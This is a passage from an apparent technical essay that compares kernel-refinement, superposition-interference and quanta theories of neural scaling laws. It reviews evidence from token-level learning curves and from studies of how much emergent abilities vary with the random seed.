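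Every kernel breaks down into eigenmodes, patterns of variation across the whole input space, each with an eigenvalue that gives its strength in the kernel. If the inputs lie evenly around a circle, for example, the eigenmodes are waves, and the slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) wrote the expected error as a sum of one term per eigenmode. They found that an extra training example removes a larger percentage of the error from modes with larger eigenvalues, so the learner gets the broad patterns right before the fine ones.

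Suppose that the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha_K)}$, where $\alpha_K$ sets how quickly the eigenvalues fall, and that every mode matters to the answer in proportion to its eigenvalue. In the simplest case that Bahri and colleagues consider, $D$ examples determine the first $D$ modes, and the loss is what remains:

$$L(D) \propto \sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+\alpha_K)} \propto D^{-\alpha_K}$$

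A fuller calculation gives the same exponent, and so does limiting the number of parameters instead of the data. The power law in the eigenvalues comes from the manifold. In $d$ dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to $f$ grows as $f^d$, and the high-frequency waves in a smooth kernel must be weak. If the kernel has $t$ continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as $i^{-(1+t/d)}$. Typically $\alpha_K = t/d$, so the exponent is again smaller when there are more dimensions.

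This is the same tail sum as in the quanta model, with eigenmodes in place of quanta. But an eigenmode is a mathematical function of the input that contributes a little to almost every prediction, whereas a circuit matters only on inputs that require it. No identifiable part of the network has to compute an eigenmode.

The simple kernel theory and the quanta model differ in how much a network can learn from data. In the kernel theory, every training example carries some information about every eigenmode, so $D$ examples are enough to learn roughly $D$ eigenmodes. In the quanta model, a network learns about a quantum only from examples that use it, so the number of quanta learned grows more slowly than the data. The kernel theory therefore predicts equal scaling exponents for parameters and data, while the quanta model predicts a smaller exponent for data. For language, the predicted difference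 is too small to distinguish the theories in practice.

Kernel regression can learn in steps when many eigenmodes share the same eigenvalue, because it learns those modes together. In one experiment by Bordelon and colleagues with 20-dimensional data, the error dropped sharply at about 20 and 210 examples, the sizes of two such groups of modes. Stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, smoothed out the drops. A sudden drop in loss is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has formed.

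### When networks learn their own features

The kernel theory treats a network's features as fixed, but real networks change their features during training, which affects their scaling exponents. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) trained an image network to tell dogs from horses. Its classification error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.307. The exponent was 0.213 for the kernel of the infinitely wide version and 0.185 for the kernel of the actual network before training.

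At a fixed amount of data, widening the network helped at first, but beyond some width its performance got worse and approached that of the kernel. Vyas and colleagues also extracted kernels from trained networks, and these kept improving as the networks saw more examples. So extra data gave the network better features as well as a better fit. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) bases its scaling law on the features after training, since the spectrum at initialisation cannot predict scaling once a network learns features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that a true understanding will need a more "mechanistic theory of feature learning."

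A network can learn features without adding circuits. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the kernel theory to a network that can strengthen and recombine its initial features. On hard tasks, where much of the answer depends on modes with small eigenvalues, this raises the exponent for training steps from its fixed-feature value $\beta$ to $2\beta/(1+\beta)$. An exponent of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The relevant features grow stronger during training, so the network learns the later modes faster than it would with fixed features. On easier tasks, the exponent for training steps stays the same. The exponent for parameters doesn't change on any task, because the network can only work with the features it started with.

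The prediction held for networks learning functions on a circle and for images of handwritten digits. On a large set of synthetic photographs, the loss followed the prediction at first, then fell faster than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues suggest a version of the model in which networks can form features outside their initial set. New circuits might form such features, but the experiment doesn't show what made the loss fall faster.

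*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer link to the quanta formula. It analyses two types of simple two-layer network that learn features, where the right answer is a sum of components of decreasing size, plus noise. If the squared size of the $i$-th component is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then until the network starts to fit the noise, the paper's result for the error gives a data exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, the same as in the quanta model. The exponents agree because the number of examples needed to distinguish a component from the noise is inversely proportional to its squared size, just as the number needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. We therefore can't use the formula to tell whether a network is learning skills or picking out directions in its input.

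Learning is also not guaranteed to be gradual once features can change. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives power laws from features that a network learns in sudden steps, starting from very small initial values. It also points out that such steps can add up to any learning curve that only falls, so a power law has to come from a power law in the data, as in the quanta model. The features are again mathematical components and need not be circuits.

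### One manifold or many clusters

Ari Brill's percolation model, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, includes both refinement and discrete skills. It represents every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points have a bond if the same function gives the right answer for both, so what a network learns about one carries over to the other. Brill assumes the bonds are random, arguing that the format of the data, such as pixels or tokens, has no special relation to the structure of the world it describes.

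The structure of the data then depends on the proportion of neighbouring points that have bonds. Below a critical threshold, the data form many separate clusters, each with its own function to learn, and these are the quanta. Above it, one giant cluster dominates, and the network's task is to approximate a single manifold. At the threshold, there are clusters of all sizes, and each is a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of 4, provided the grid has at least six dimensions.

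Refinement also happens inside each cluster. If a network devotes $m$ units of capacity to a cluster, the loss there falls as $m^{-c/d}$, where $c$ is 2 for an approximation with constant pieces and 4 for one with linear pieces. The best network divides its capacity between refining large clusters and starting on small ones. This is the trade-off between better circuits and new ones described earlier, and it has the same solution. The slower process sets the scaling exponent, which is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $c/d$ for parameters, and the smaller of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $c/d$ for data.

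Brill calculates that $\alpha = 1$ at the threshold. With linear pieces, $c/d$ is also 1, so the two processes have the same exponent for parameters. For data, the clusters set the exponent, which is 0.5. A network in this regime learns many quanta in parallel, each gradually. Even a prediction that depends on a single quantum might then improve smoothly, which would make the two theories harder to tell apart on individual tokens.

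One step in the calculation of $\alpha$ is questionable. In percolation theory, the number of clusters of size $s$ at the threshold is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. Brill ranks each cluster by the proportion of *points* that belong to clusters at least as large, which is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$. Size then falls with rank $k$ as $k^{-2}$, which gives $\alpha = 1$. But a cluster's rank is the number of *clusters* at least as large, which is proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, so size falls only as $k^{-2/3}$. The quanta derivation requires an exponent greater than 1, so with this ranking it would no longer produce a power law.

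Brill's simulations can't resolve this, because Brill grew each cluster outward from a single starting point, and a randomly chosen point is more likely to belong to a large cluster. Brill also used nearest-neighbour regression instead of neural networks and gave the learner each point's cluster label. The simulated losses matched the predicted curves well, which supports the formula for dividing capacity but does not show that real data form such clusters.

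The model doesn't require real data to be near the threshold either. Brill suggests that it might be because people choose datasets that machines can learn. Almost nothing generalises from one example to another far below the threshold, while far above it the manifold has nearly as many dimensions as the whole data space, so learning is extremely slow.

### Can interpolation explain an induction head?

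Induction heads are a problem for a pure refinement theory because they can continue repeated random strings, which have no close neighbours in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens, so a training set contains almost none of them. A learner that blended the continuations of the most similar texts would fail on these strings, whereas the induction circuit can copy any tokens.

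A defender of refinement can reply that the manifold lies in the network's representation, not in the raw text. If the representation already records which token followed the current one last time, a repeated random string is close to an ordinary repeated phrase, and interpolation between them works. But the network has to compute that record, and in this case the induction circuit computes it. Refinement can explain how a network makes better use of a representation, but not how the network acquired that representation. Sharma and Kaplan mention the relationship between data manifolds and circuits as a subject for future work.

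A better reply accepts that circuits exist but denies that scaling adds many more of them. Two-layer models already have induction heads and gain nearly as much from earlier text as far larger models do. Perhaps small models already have most of the important circuits, and larger ones run them more precisely. This explanation would assume less than the quanta theory, which relies on an enormous number of rare skills that nobody has observed individually. That is an advantage, though it would count for more if the measured dimension of language had matched the scaling exponent.

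The refinement theory also predicts that models of different sizes on the same power law should map the data to manifolds of the same dimension. Sharma and Kaplan found that this held to within about 10% for their student networks and for CIFAR-10, with the dimension rising slightly as the networks grew. They also suggest that a manifold could be shaped like a pancake, so thin in some directions that only very large networks can resolve its thickness. A network that began to resolve a new direction would represent a property of the data that smaller networks don't, and it would be hard to say whether it had refined an old approximation or learned something new.

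## The case for less interference between features

The third theory is that wider models predict better because their features overlap less. A transformer represents each position in a text as a fixed-length list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width, $m$. Large language models have widths of a few thousand, but their vocabularies contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and they probably represent millions of more abstract features as well. The features can't all have their own dimension, so the model represents them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. As a result, anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference. On this theory, interference causes much of the reducible loss.

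### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a model must store two features, "this text is in French" and "this text is computer code", in a single number. Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1. The model can store French as a positive number and code as a negative one. It reads French as the stored number if that is positive and as 0 otherwise, and it reads code the same way after reversing the sign. A French novel might be stored as 0.8, which the model correctly reads as 0.8 for French and 0 for code. But a program with French comments might have French at 0.8 and code at 0.5. The stored number is then 0.3, so the model reads French as 0.3 and code as 0, both too low.

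If each feature is active in 1% of texts, independently of the other, they clash in 1 in 10,000 texts. A model that used the number only for French would be wrong about code in 1 in 100 texts. Sharing is therefore much better, and its advantage grows as the features get rarer.

The reading rule has to be nonlinear, like the ReLU in this example. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a ReLU recovers two such features almost perfectly if they are rare enough. Any linear rule leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, because the stored number gives only the difference between the two strengths.

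### Why the loss would fall as 1/m

Liu, Liu and Gore connected superposition to scaling laws in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. They used a toy model that Anthropic researchers had introduced in 2022. It receives a list $x$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, compresses the list to $m$ numbers, and tries to reconstruct it:

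$$y = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is one feature's direction, and the biases $b$ can suppress weak readings. The loss is the squared difference between $y$ and $x$. Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

With weak superposition, the model gives the most frequent features nearly perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest. In the extreme case, it stores exactly $m$ features without error. Each missing feature adds a loss roughly proportional to its frequency, so the total is proportional to $\sum_{k>m} p_k$, where $p_k$ is now the frequency of the $k$-th feature. This is the tail sum from the quanta model, so frequencies that fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ give a loss that falls as $m^{-\alpha}$.

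With strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from their overlaps. The dependence on width follows in three steps:

1. Take two random directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, and rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap of the two directions is then the first coordinate of the second one. Its $m$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and none of them is special, so the squared overlap averages $1/m$.
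2. A reading of one feature picks up every other active feature, multiplied by its overlap. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so these contributions partly cancel, and their variances add. With $E$ other features active, the noise has a variance proportional to $E/m$.
3. The squared error is roughly proportional to this variance, so it falls as $1/m$.

Careful arrangement of the directions barely helps. For $n_f$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be lower than

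$$\frac{n_f - m}{m(n_f - 1)}$$

a result known as the Welch bound. Three directions in a plane, spaced 120° apart, have squared overlaps of exactly 1/4, the lowest possible average. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to $1/m$, which random directions already achieve. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 3%.

The derivation doesn't assume a power law in the data. The result depends on how many features are active at once, and hardly at all on the total number. Many frequency distributions therefore give the same exponent, 1, which is why Liu and colleagues call the scaling robust. But if the distribution is so steep that a few common features dominate, the geometry changes and the exponent approaches $2\alpha$. The two exponents are equal at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the change presumably happens around there.

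On the quanta account, language has an $\alpha$ near 0.083, which would put it far from that exception. Doubling the width would then cut the width-dependent part of the loss by about 6% with weak superposition and by half with strong superposition.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues looked for strong superposition in four families of open-weight language models. They examined the language-model head, the final matrix that turns a model's activations into a score for each token. They treated each token as a feature and its row in this matrix as the feature's direction. They then measured the interference between rows and the rows' lengths, which would be near zero for tokens the model had left out. They concluded that the models were in strong superposition. Token frequencies fell as a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model predicts that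 loss falls as $1/m$. Fitting loss against width gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

This is close to 1, though the difference is more than twice the stated margin. It is also a much better match than the refinement theory gave with the measured dimension of GPT-2. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the head and does not show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network.

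Tokens are also an easy case for the interference theory. Every model, even a small one, has a row for each token in its vocabulary and needs to use most of those rows to predict text at all. A model could represent every token and still lack the circuit for adding two numbers. The quanta theory is mainly about computations like addition, and we can't tell from the rows of the head whether a model has learned them.

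Wider models usually have more layers too, so fitting against width alone can make improvements that came from depth look like effects of width.

### Separating width from depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from June, give depth its own term. They propose that for large, well-trained models the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{floor}} + c_m\,m^{-1} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-1} + c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3}$$

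where $\ell$ is the number of layers and $\tau$ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate over all steps. The exponents come from general mechanisms. The width term is interference. The depth term arises because many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out, as with repeated measurements. The training term comes from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, whose gradients fade as a model's predictions become more confident. Data and architecture affect the coefficients $c_\tau$, $c_m$ and $c_\ell$ but leave the exponents alone.

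The formula also implies a scaling law for parameters. A transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, and for a fixed number $N$ the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term. Width and depth then both grow as $N^{1/3}$, so the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-1/3}$ if training time is not the limit. For the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022, Liu and Gore estimate an ideal ratio of width to depth of about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the loss above the floor by less than 5%.

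The evidence for the training term is the strongest. Liu and Gore fitted four Pythia models with the exponent free to vary and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For width and depth, they fitted three constants to only six Pythia models, and they acknowledge that this result is less conclusive. Michaud and colleagues had already described models from the same family with a single power law in parameters, with an exponent of 0.083, so these few points evidently don't determine which form is right. The Hoffmann models cover more shapes and support both terms better, although Liu and Gore excluded those with too little training. The Farseer models fit the $N^{-1/3}$ law, but their width is exactly proportional to their depth, so they can't show how much each contributes.

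Liu and Gore allow for theories based on frequencies. They suggest that the exponents may depend on the data early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the fixed exponents apply later, as the predictions sharpen. The quanta model might then describe an early phase of training, but not the phase that matters most for current language models.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later disagreed with Liu and Gore about how a model's proportions should change with size. It pointed out that the $1/m$ law alone does not determine the best depth, since widening a model of fixed size means removing layers. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grew as $N^{0.46}$ and the best width as only $N^{0.27}$, so larger models should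 be deeper relative to their width. Liu and Gore's formula implies that the proportions should stay the same. The two results may still be compatible, because the formula is meant for large models, and the study used small ones that processed text byte by byte.

Sun and colleagues also tried to measure superposition across the whole network. For each trained model, they calculated how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input and how much the responses to different changes overlap, then combined the two into one number. At each size from 10 million parameters upwards, shapes with lower values tended to have lower losses, with a correlation of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, there was almost no relationship.

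A low value doesn't necessarily mean that features are cleanly separated. In a toy version of the experiment, the value fell late in the sweep even though the network did slightly worse than one that always gave the average answer. Sun and colleagues interpret the language model results as reduced amplification of errors, but they acknowledge that showing causation would require changing the amplification while keeping the architecture fixed.

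### Learning everything at once

If all features share the same dimensions, training might also improve them together instead of one after another. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested this by training a "student" to copy a "teacher" that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a set amount.

Without superposition, the student has a separate dimension for each feature and learns each at a rate proportional to its frequency. If the teacher treats all features equally, the loss falls as a power of training time, with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, as in the quanta model. This exponent is 0.09 for $\alpha = 0.1$. When Chen and colleagues gave the student fewer dimensions, 512 for example, so that it received the features only as a random mixture, the exponent rose to about 1 in the middle of training, regardless of the feature frequencies.

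After the same amount of training, the parameters of the student without superposition showed that it had learned about 400 features and barely started learning the rest. In the student with superposition, each parameter affected both common and rare features, so all 1,024 features improved in parallel. If language models learn this way, the loss on rare and common tokens should fall together, without a separate drop for each skill.

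Chen and colleagues' results probably do not carry over to language models. They fixed the random mixture in advance, whereas a language model learns its own directions and can give important features more room. The faster learning also ends when the student reaches the limit set by its width. Chen and colleagues cannot explain why the exponent is 1, because it appears only with the ReLU and biases, which their mathematical analysis leaves out. It also differs from the exponent of 1/3 that Liu and Gore find in language models, though language models use a softmax and the toy model does not.

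### What a smaller model lacks

The two theories differ on what a small model lacks. Suppose a large model represents the feature "this is the record of a chess game" and has circuits that use it to predict moves. On the modular account, a small model may have neither, so its extra loss falls on the tokens where the feature and circuits would help. On the superposition account, the small model already represents the feature but reads this and every other feature with more noise, so its extra loss is spread over far more tokens.

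The theories also predict different results from changing the training data. If the frequency with which skills are used fell more steeply with rank, the quanta model would predict a larger exponent. The superposition theory would predict the same exponent with a different coefficient, as long as the distribution did not become too steep. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law for models trained on random walks, even though the data contained no power law. This result is easier to explain if frequencies don't set the exponent.

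Both accounts can hold in the same toy model, at different widths. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, September 2026) trained Anthropic's model on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. At small widths, the model gave some features directions of roughly equal length and the others directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width $m$ increased, the model represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them. The loss fell only slowly below that width, and approximately as $1/m$ above it.

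The reason is a trade-off. Leaving out a feature costs the same at any width, because the model is wrong whenever the feature is active. Including it exposes its reading to interference from the other active features, and that cost shrinks as $m$ grows. Guo and colleagues calculate that the two costs balance at a width of roughly

$$m^* \sim E\ln\frac{n_f}{E}$$

up to a constant factor. With 50 of 10,000 features active, the expression gives 265. For a language model with a million features, 100 of them active at once, it would give about 900, but nobody knows the real numbers.

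When some features in this experiment are more frequent than others, the model represents the common ones first and adds rarer ones as it gets wider, in roughly the order that the quanta theory predicts. Uneven frequencies also raise the critical width, so the model keeps adding features over a larger range of widths. Once it represents them all, more width reduces the interference between them, though frequent features still get more room and have less interference. The model gains features because added width reduces interference, which makes another feature worth including.

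It is uncertain whether language models are above or below such a threshold. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that they are above it, at least for tokens. But a model could represent every token and still lack rare concepts, and Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which narrow models trained to imitate a larger one reached a loss floor, apparently because they had discarded features. The threshold Guo and colleagues found may also be a poor guide to language, because they studied only moderately uneven frequencies, such as those falling as $k^{-0.2}$, and token frequencies in real text fall much more steeply.

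### From features to circuits

The toy model in these experiments only has to reproduce its input, whereas a circuit has to compute something new, such as whether a text is both in French and about cooking. Shi and colleagues stress that computing features can require much more capacity than storing them. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer of width $m$ can store grows exponentially with $m$. But if a network of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision must be able to compute any chosen list of such "both" features, the list can grow only about as fast as $m^2$. The number of parameters in a layer also grows as $m^2$, which fits the quanta model's assumption that circuits take up parameters. The $m^2$ limit applies to whole families of tasks, though, and a particular computation may need much less capacity.

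Doubling a model's width would therefore halve the squared overlap between features and give the model about four times as many parameters per layer for building circuits. Both effects could lower the loss, but the total fall in loss would not show how much each contributed.

Less interference between features might also make new circuits usable. This is conjecture, since none of the superposition papers tests it on circuits in a language model, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a circuit works only if it reads ten features correctly, and a reading fails when interference exceeds 0.5. With 20 other features active at strength 1, the noise has a variance of $20/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between readings, the circuit works 24% of the time at width 100, 88% at width 400 and almost always at width 1,600. Each fourfold increase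 in width divides the squared interference by four, but the first increase produces most of the improvement in the circuit.

A gradual reduction in noise could thus produce a fairly sudden new ability. Training might not build such a circuit at all in a narrow model, because it would usually fail there and barely reduce the loss. Researchers could test part of this idea by adding noise to the features a circuit reads in a wide model, until the interference matches that in a narrower model. If the circuit stops working when the noise reaches roughly the level found in the widest models that lack it, interference would be a good candidate explanation for why smaller models never learned it.

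## Is learning stepwise beneath the smooth average?

Michaud and colleagues evaluated seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text to look for the sudden drops in token loss that the added-circuits theory predicts. They found some sudden drops, but the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes.

### Loss on individual tokens

In the simplest version of the quanta model, every token has one of two losses, so a plot of all the losses should have two peaks. The real distribution had a single peak near zero, which grew with model size. Those easy tokens added little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the models had given a probability between 3% and 0.1%. The missing second peak is only weak evidence against the theory, because the two levels surely differ from token to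 token. For example, an unfamiliar surname has a high loss even for a model with every relevant skill.

Defenders of the theory can reply that most predictions are polygenic, meaning that they draw on several skills. Guessing the next word of a French recipe, for example, might depend on French grammar, cooking vocabulary and knowledge of the dish, each learned at a different model size.

This reply makes the theory hard to refute. It also assumes that the reductions in loss from different quanta add up. If predicting a token requires all its quanta together, just as computing a parity requires every bit, the loss on that token drops only once, when the model learns the last quantum. The theory doesn't specify which tokens work this way.

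A stricter test is whether groups of tokens improve together. Learning a quantum should improve predictions of many tokens at the same time, even if each token's loss curve reflects several quanta. If skills are refined gradually, there is less reason to expect unrelated-looking passages that share a skill to improve at the same moment. Seven model sizes are far too few for this test, but a single training run can provide hundreds of snapshots.

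### Fitting a step to every token

The largest study of token-level learning covers more than 110 training runs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens along three axes:

- Training steps: a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.
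- Data: 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, on 1 to 35 billion tokens.
- Model size: 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The size measure was computation per token, because many of the models use only some of their parameters at a time.

For data and model size, they tuned the training settings and used the best results at each scale. They then fitted the loss on each token $i$ with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

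$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(x-t_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the position along the axis, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss after it. The centre of the drop, $t_i$, is the token's learning time, which is a model size when the axis is model size.

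To find out what gives the average curve its shape, Wang and colleagues separated when tokens improve from how they improve:

1. The slope of each sigmoid is a bell-shaped pulse centred on $t_i$. Shifting all the pulses to a common centre and averaging them gives a shared pulse, $g$.
2. Counting the learning times gives their distribution, $w(t)$, which the paper calls the learning-time spectrum.
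3. Placing a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time and adding the copies gives a prediction for how fast the average loss falls:

$$-\frac{dL}{dx} \approx \int w(t)\,g(x-t)\,dt$$

This reconstruction closely matched the measured rate along all three axes. The learning times roughly followed a power law: many tokens were learned early, and progressively fewer later. In further tests on a 19-million-parameter model, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate, across several data mixtures and two ways of splitting text into tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shape of the scaling law comes mainly from when tokens are learned.

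The arithmetic is the same as in the quanta model, with tokens in place of quanta. If $w(t)$ falls as $t^{-(\alpha_S+1)}$ and every drop has the same size, the share of tokens still unlearned after $S$ steps is proportional to $S^{-\alpha_S}$. Wang and colleagues explain the distribution of learning times by a hierarchy of patterns, much as Minniti and colleagues explain use frequencies. In their account, a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every pattern it needs, so its loss drops once even if it depends on several patterns.

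The order of learning also makes sense. Models learned rare tokens later than common ones, and they learned tokens that required a long stretch of earlier text later than those they could predict from the last few words. On average, they learned code later than books and general web text.

In a controlled test of whether the data shape the loss curve, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on modulo-23 arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. When every length was equally common, the model learned short expressions first and long ones last, but the average loss fell roughly in a straight line. Stepwise learning in order of difficulty therefore produces a power law only if the learning times also have the right distribution.

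Wang and colleagues used learning times to speed up training. They measured when a reference model learned each of a billion candidate tokens, then ranked passages by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Starting from step 2,000, they trained on more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture, but the fitted floor of the training loss was higher.

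In the arithmetic task, the most useful expressions to add were those the reference model had learned at about the same stage of training. Adding them made the model learn more expressions early, and the drops in loss kept much the same shape.

### Does the sigmoid create the step?

Fitting a sigmoid to a token's loss curve assumes a single drop between two flat stretches, though that drop can be gradual. If the loss fell in three stages, the fit would either merge them into one broad drop or follow the largest and leave the others as noise. It would therefore hide the polygenic tokens, which Michaud and colleagues found to be the most common.

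The fit can also make a smooth decline look like a step. Suppose a token's loss falls as $S^{-1/2}$. The loss halves between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then takes until step 16,000 to halve again. Plotted against the number of steps over a run of 100,000, this power law looks much like an early drop followed by a plateau. Wang and colleagues argue from representative examples that individual tokens don't follow power laws, but a better test would be to fit both a step-like curve and a power law to the same tokens and compare the errors.

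*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, by contrast, reports pretraining OLMo-2 models on several amounts of data and tracking the loss on each token. The curves were noisy and varied, with no obvious shared form, though power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The clean scaling law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. These results agree with Wang and colleagues that the average hides a lot of variety, but they don't support a universal step.

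It is hard to judge how sudden the drops are from the published numbers, because the 2026 study gives its median sharpness, 0.313, without a unit. At that value, a token takes 14 units to go from 10% to 90% of its drop. That would be almost instantaneous if a unit were one training step, but 14,000 steps if it were a thousand. The median drop is modest, at 0.815. In nats, that means the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 10% to 23%. This looks more like one of several improvements than a change from not knowing the token to knowing it.

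The close match between the reconstructed and measured rates doesn't settle whether learning is stepwise either. Where the distribution of learning times changes little over the width of a pulse, the integral depends almost only on the pulse's area, so a pulse several times as wide with the same area would give nearly the same result. Across seven kinds of text, the average pulse also matched the overall one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 (1 means identical shapes). But the slope of every sigmoid has the same bell shape, differing only in height and width, so if the researchers computed the pulses from the fitted curves, as their formulas suggest, much of this agreement comes from the fit itself.

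In an earlier solvable model of stepwise learning by Nam and colleagues, a skill learned ten times later also takes ten times as long to form, so sharpness should be inversely proportional to learning time. Wang and colleagues found no strong relationship between sharpness and learning time in the arithmetic task. If the same holds for language, it would conflict with the earlier model. Either late skills form faster than that model implies, or a token's drop is something other than the formation of one skill.

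The speed-up is good evidence that learning times are useful, but not that learning is stepwise. A passage whose loss is about to fall quickly is worth training on whether the loss falls in a step or smoothly. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that adjusted the data throughout training, using a smooth power law to predict each passage's future loss, and it gained about as much (12%).

Even a real, sharp drop in loss would not prove that a circuit had formed. The model might instead have memorised a fact, or noise from interference might have fallen enough for an existing circuit to work. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* derives a power law from a series of sharp transitions. At each transition, the learner recovers another direction in the data, which need not correspond to a circuit. Researchers have to look inside the network to connect a drop with a circuit.

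### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Every training run begins with random parameter values, set by a number called the seed. Michaud later checked whether the sudden drops across model sizes were due to the choice of seed, and found that many apparent jumps at 160 million parameters varied with it.

Among 10 million tokens, some will show a large drop in loss by chance. Suppose the loss on each token is normally distributed across otherwise identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats. Even if the larger model were no better, about 2,000 of the tokens would show a drop of at least 2.5 nats, and a search for the sharpest curves would find these first.

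Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different seeds and showed tokens whose losses dropped at nearly the same point in each run. The two results are compatible. Successive snapshots of a training run come from the same network, and fitting a sigmoid to many of them smooths out some of the noise. Across model sizes, every point is a separate network, and a jump may depend on only two of them. The model in the 2026 study was also much larger, and the study shows only representative tokens, so it is unclear how often the timing differs between seeds. The seeds agree about timing in training steps, which gives little support to the learning "times" on the model-size axis, where each of the 60 models was again a separate run.

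Variation between seeds may also arise because networks learn a real skill suddenly, but at unpredictable times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten differently seeded Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

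When a model learned the task, the probability it gave the right digit jumped between one snapshot and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Attention patterns that could copy the sequence appeared in the same interval, and inserting the later patterns into the earlier snapshot reproduced most of the improvement. In this case, at least, the drop in loss reflected a change in the model's circuitry. The main tests used one prompt per task, though Baherwani and colleagues also checked their findings on several prompts.

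They saw the same randomness in a one-layer transformer that had to learn 16 parities, each with three relevant bits. The loss fell in a series of jumps, one for each parity learned. All the parities were equally common, and networks with different seeds learned them in different orders. This does not contradict the quanta theory, which does not predict an order in such a case. But language must involve many skills of similar usefulness, so two language models with the same loss could have quite different sets of them.

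Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied such luck across hundreds of seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that could not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seeds.

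There was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. For example, no network with fewer than three layers could do the longer sums. So in a series with one model per size, the size at which an ability first appears can be much larger than the size it requires.

When a token's loss varies with the seed, researchers could train many models of the same size and plot their losses on that token. Two clusters would suggest that some models learned a skill and others didn't, while a single cluster would suggest ordinary noise or gradual learning. The average over seeds cannot distinguish these cases, because it also changes smoothly with size if larger models are more likely to learn the skill.

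### The dispute over emergent abilities

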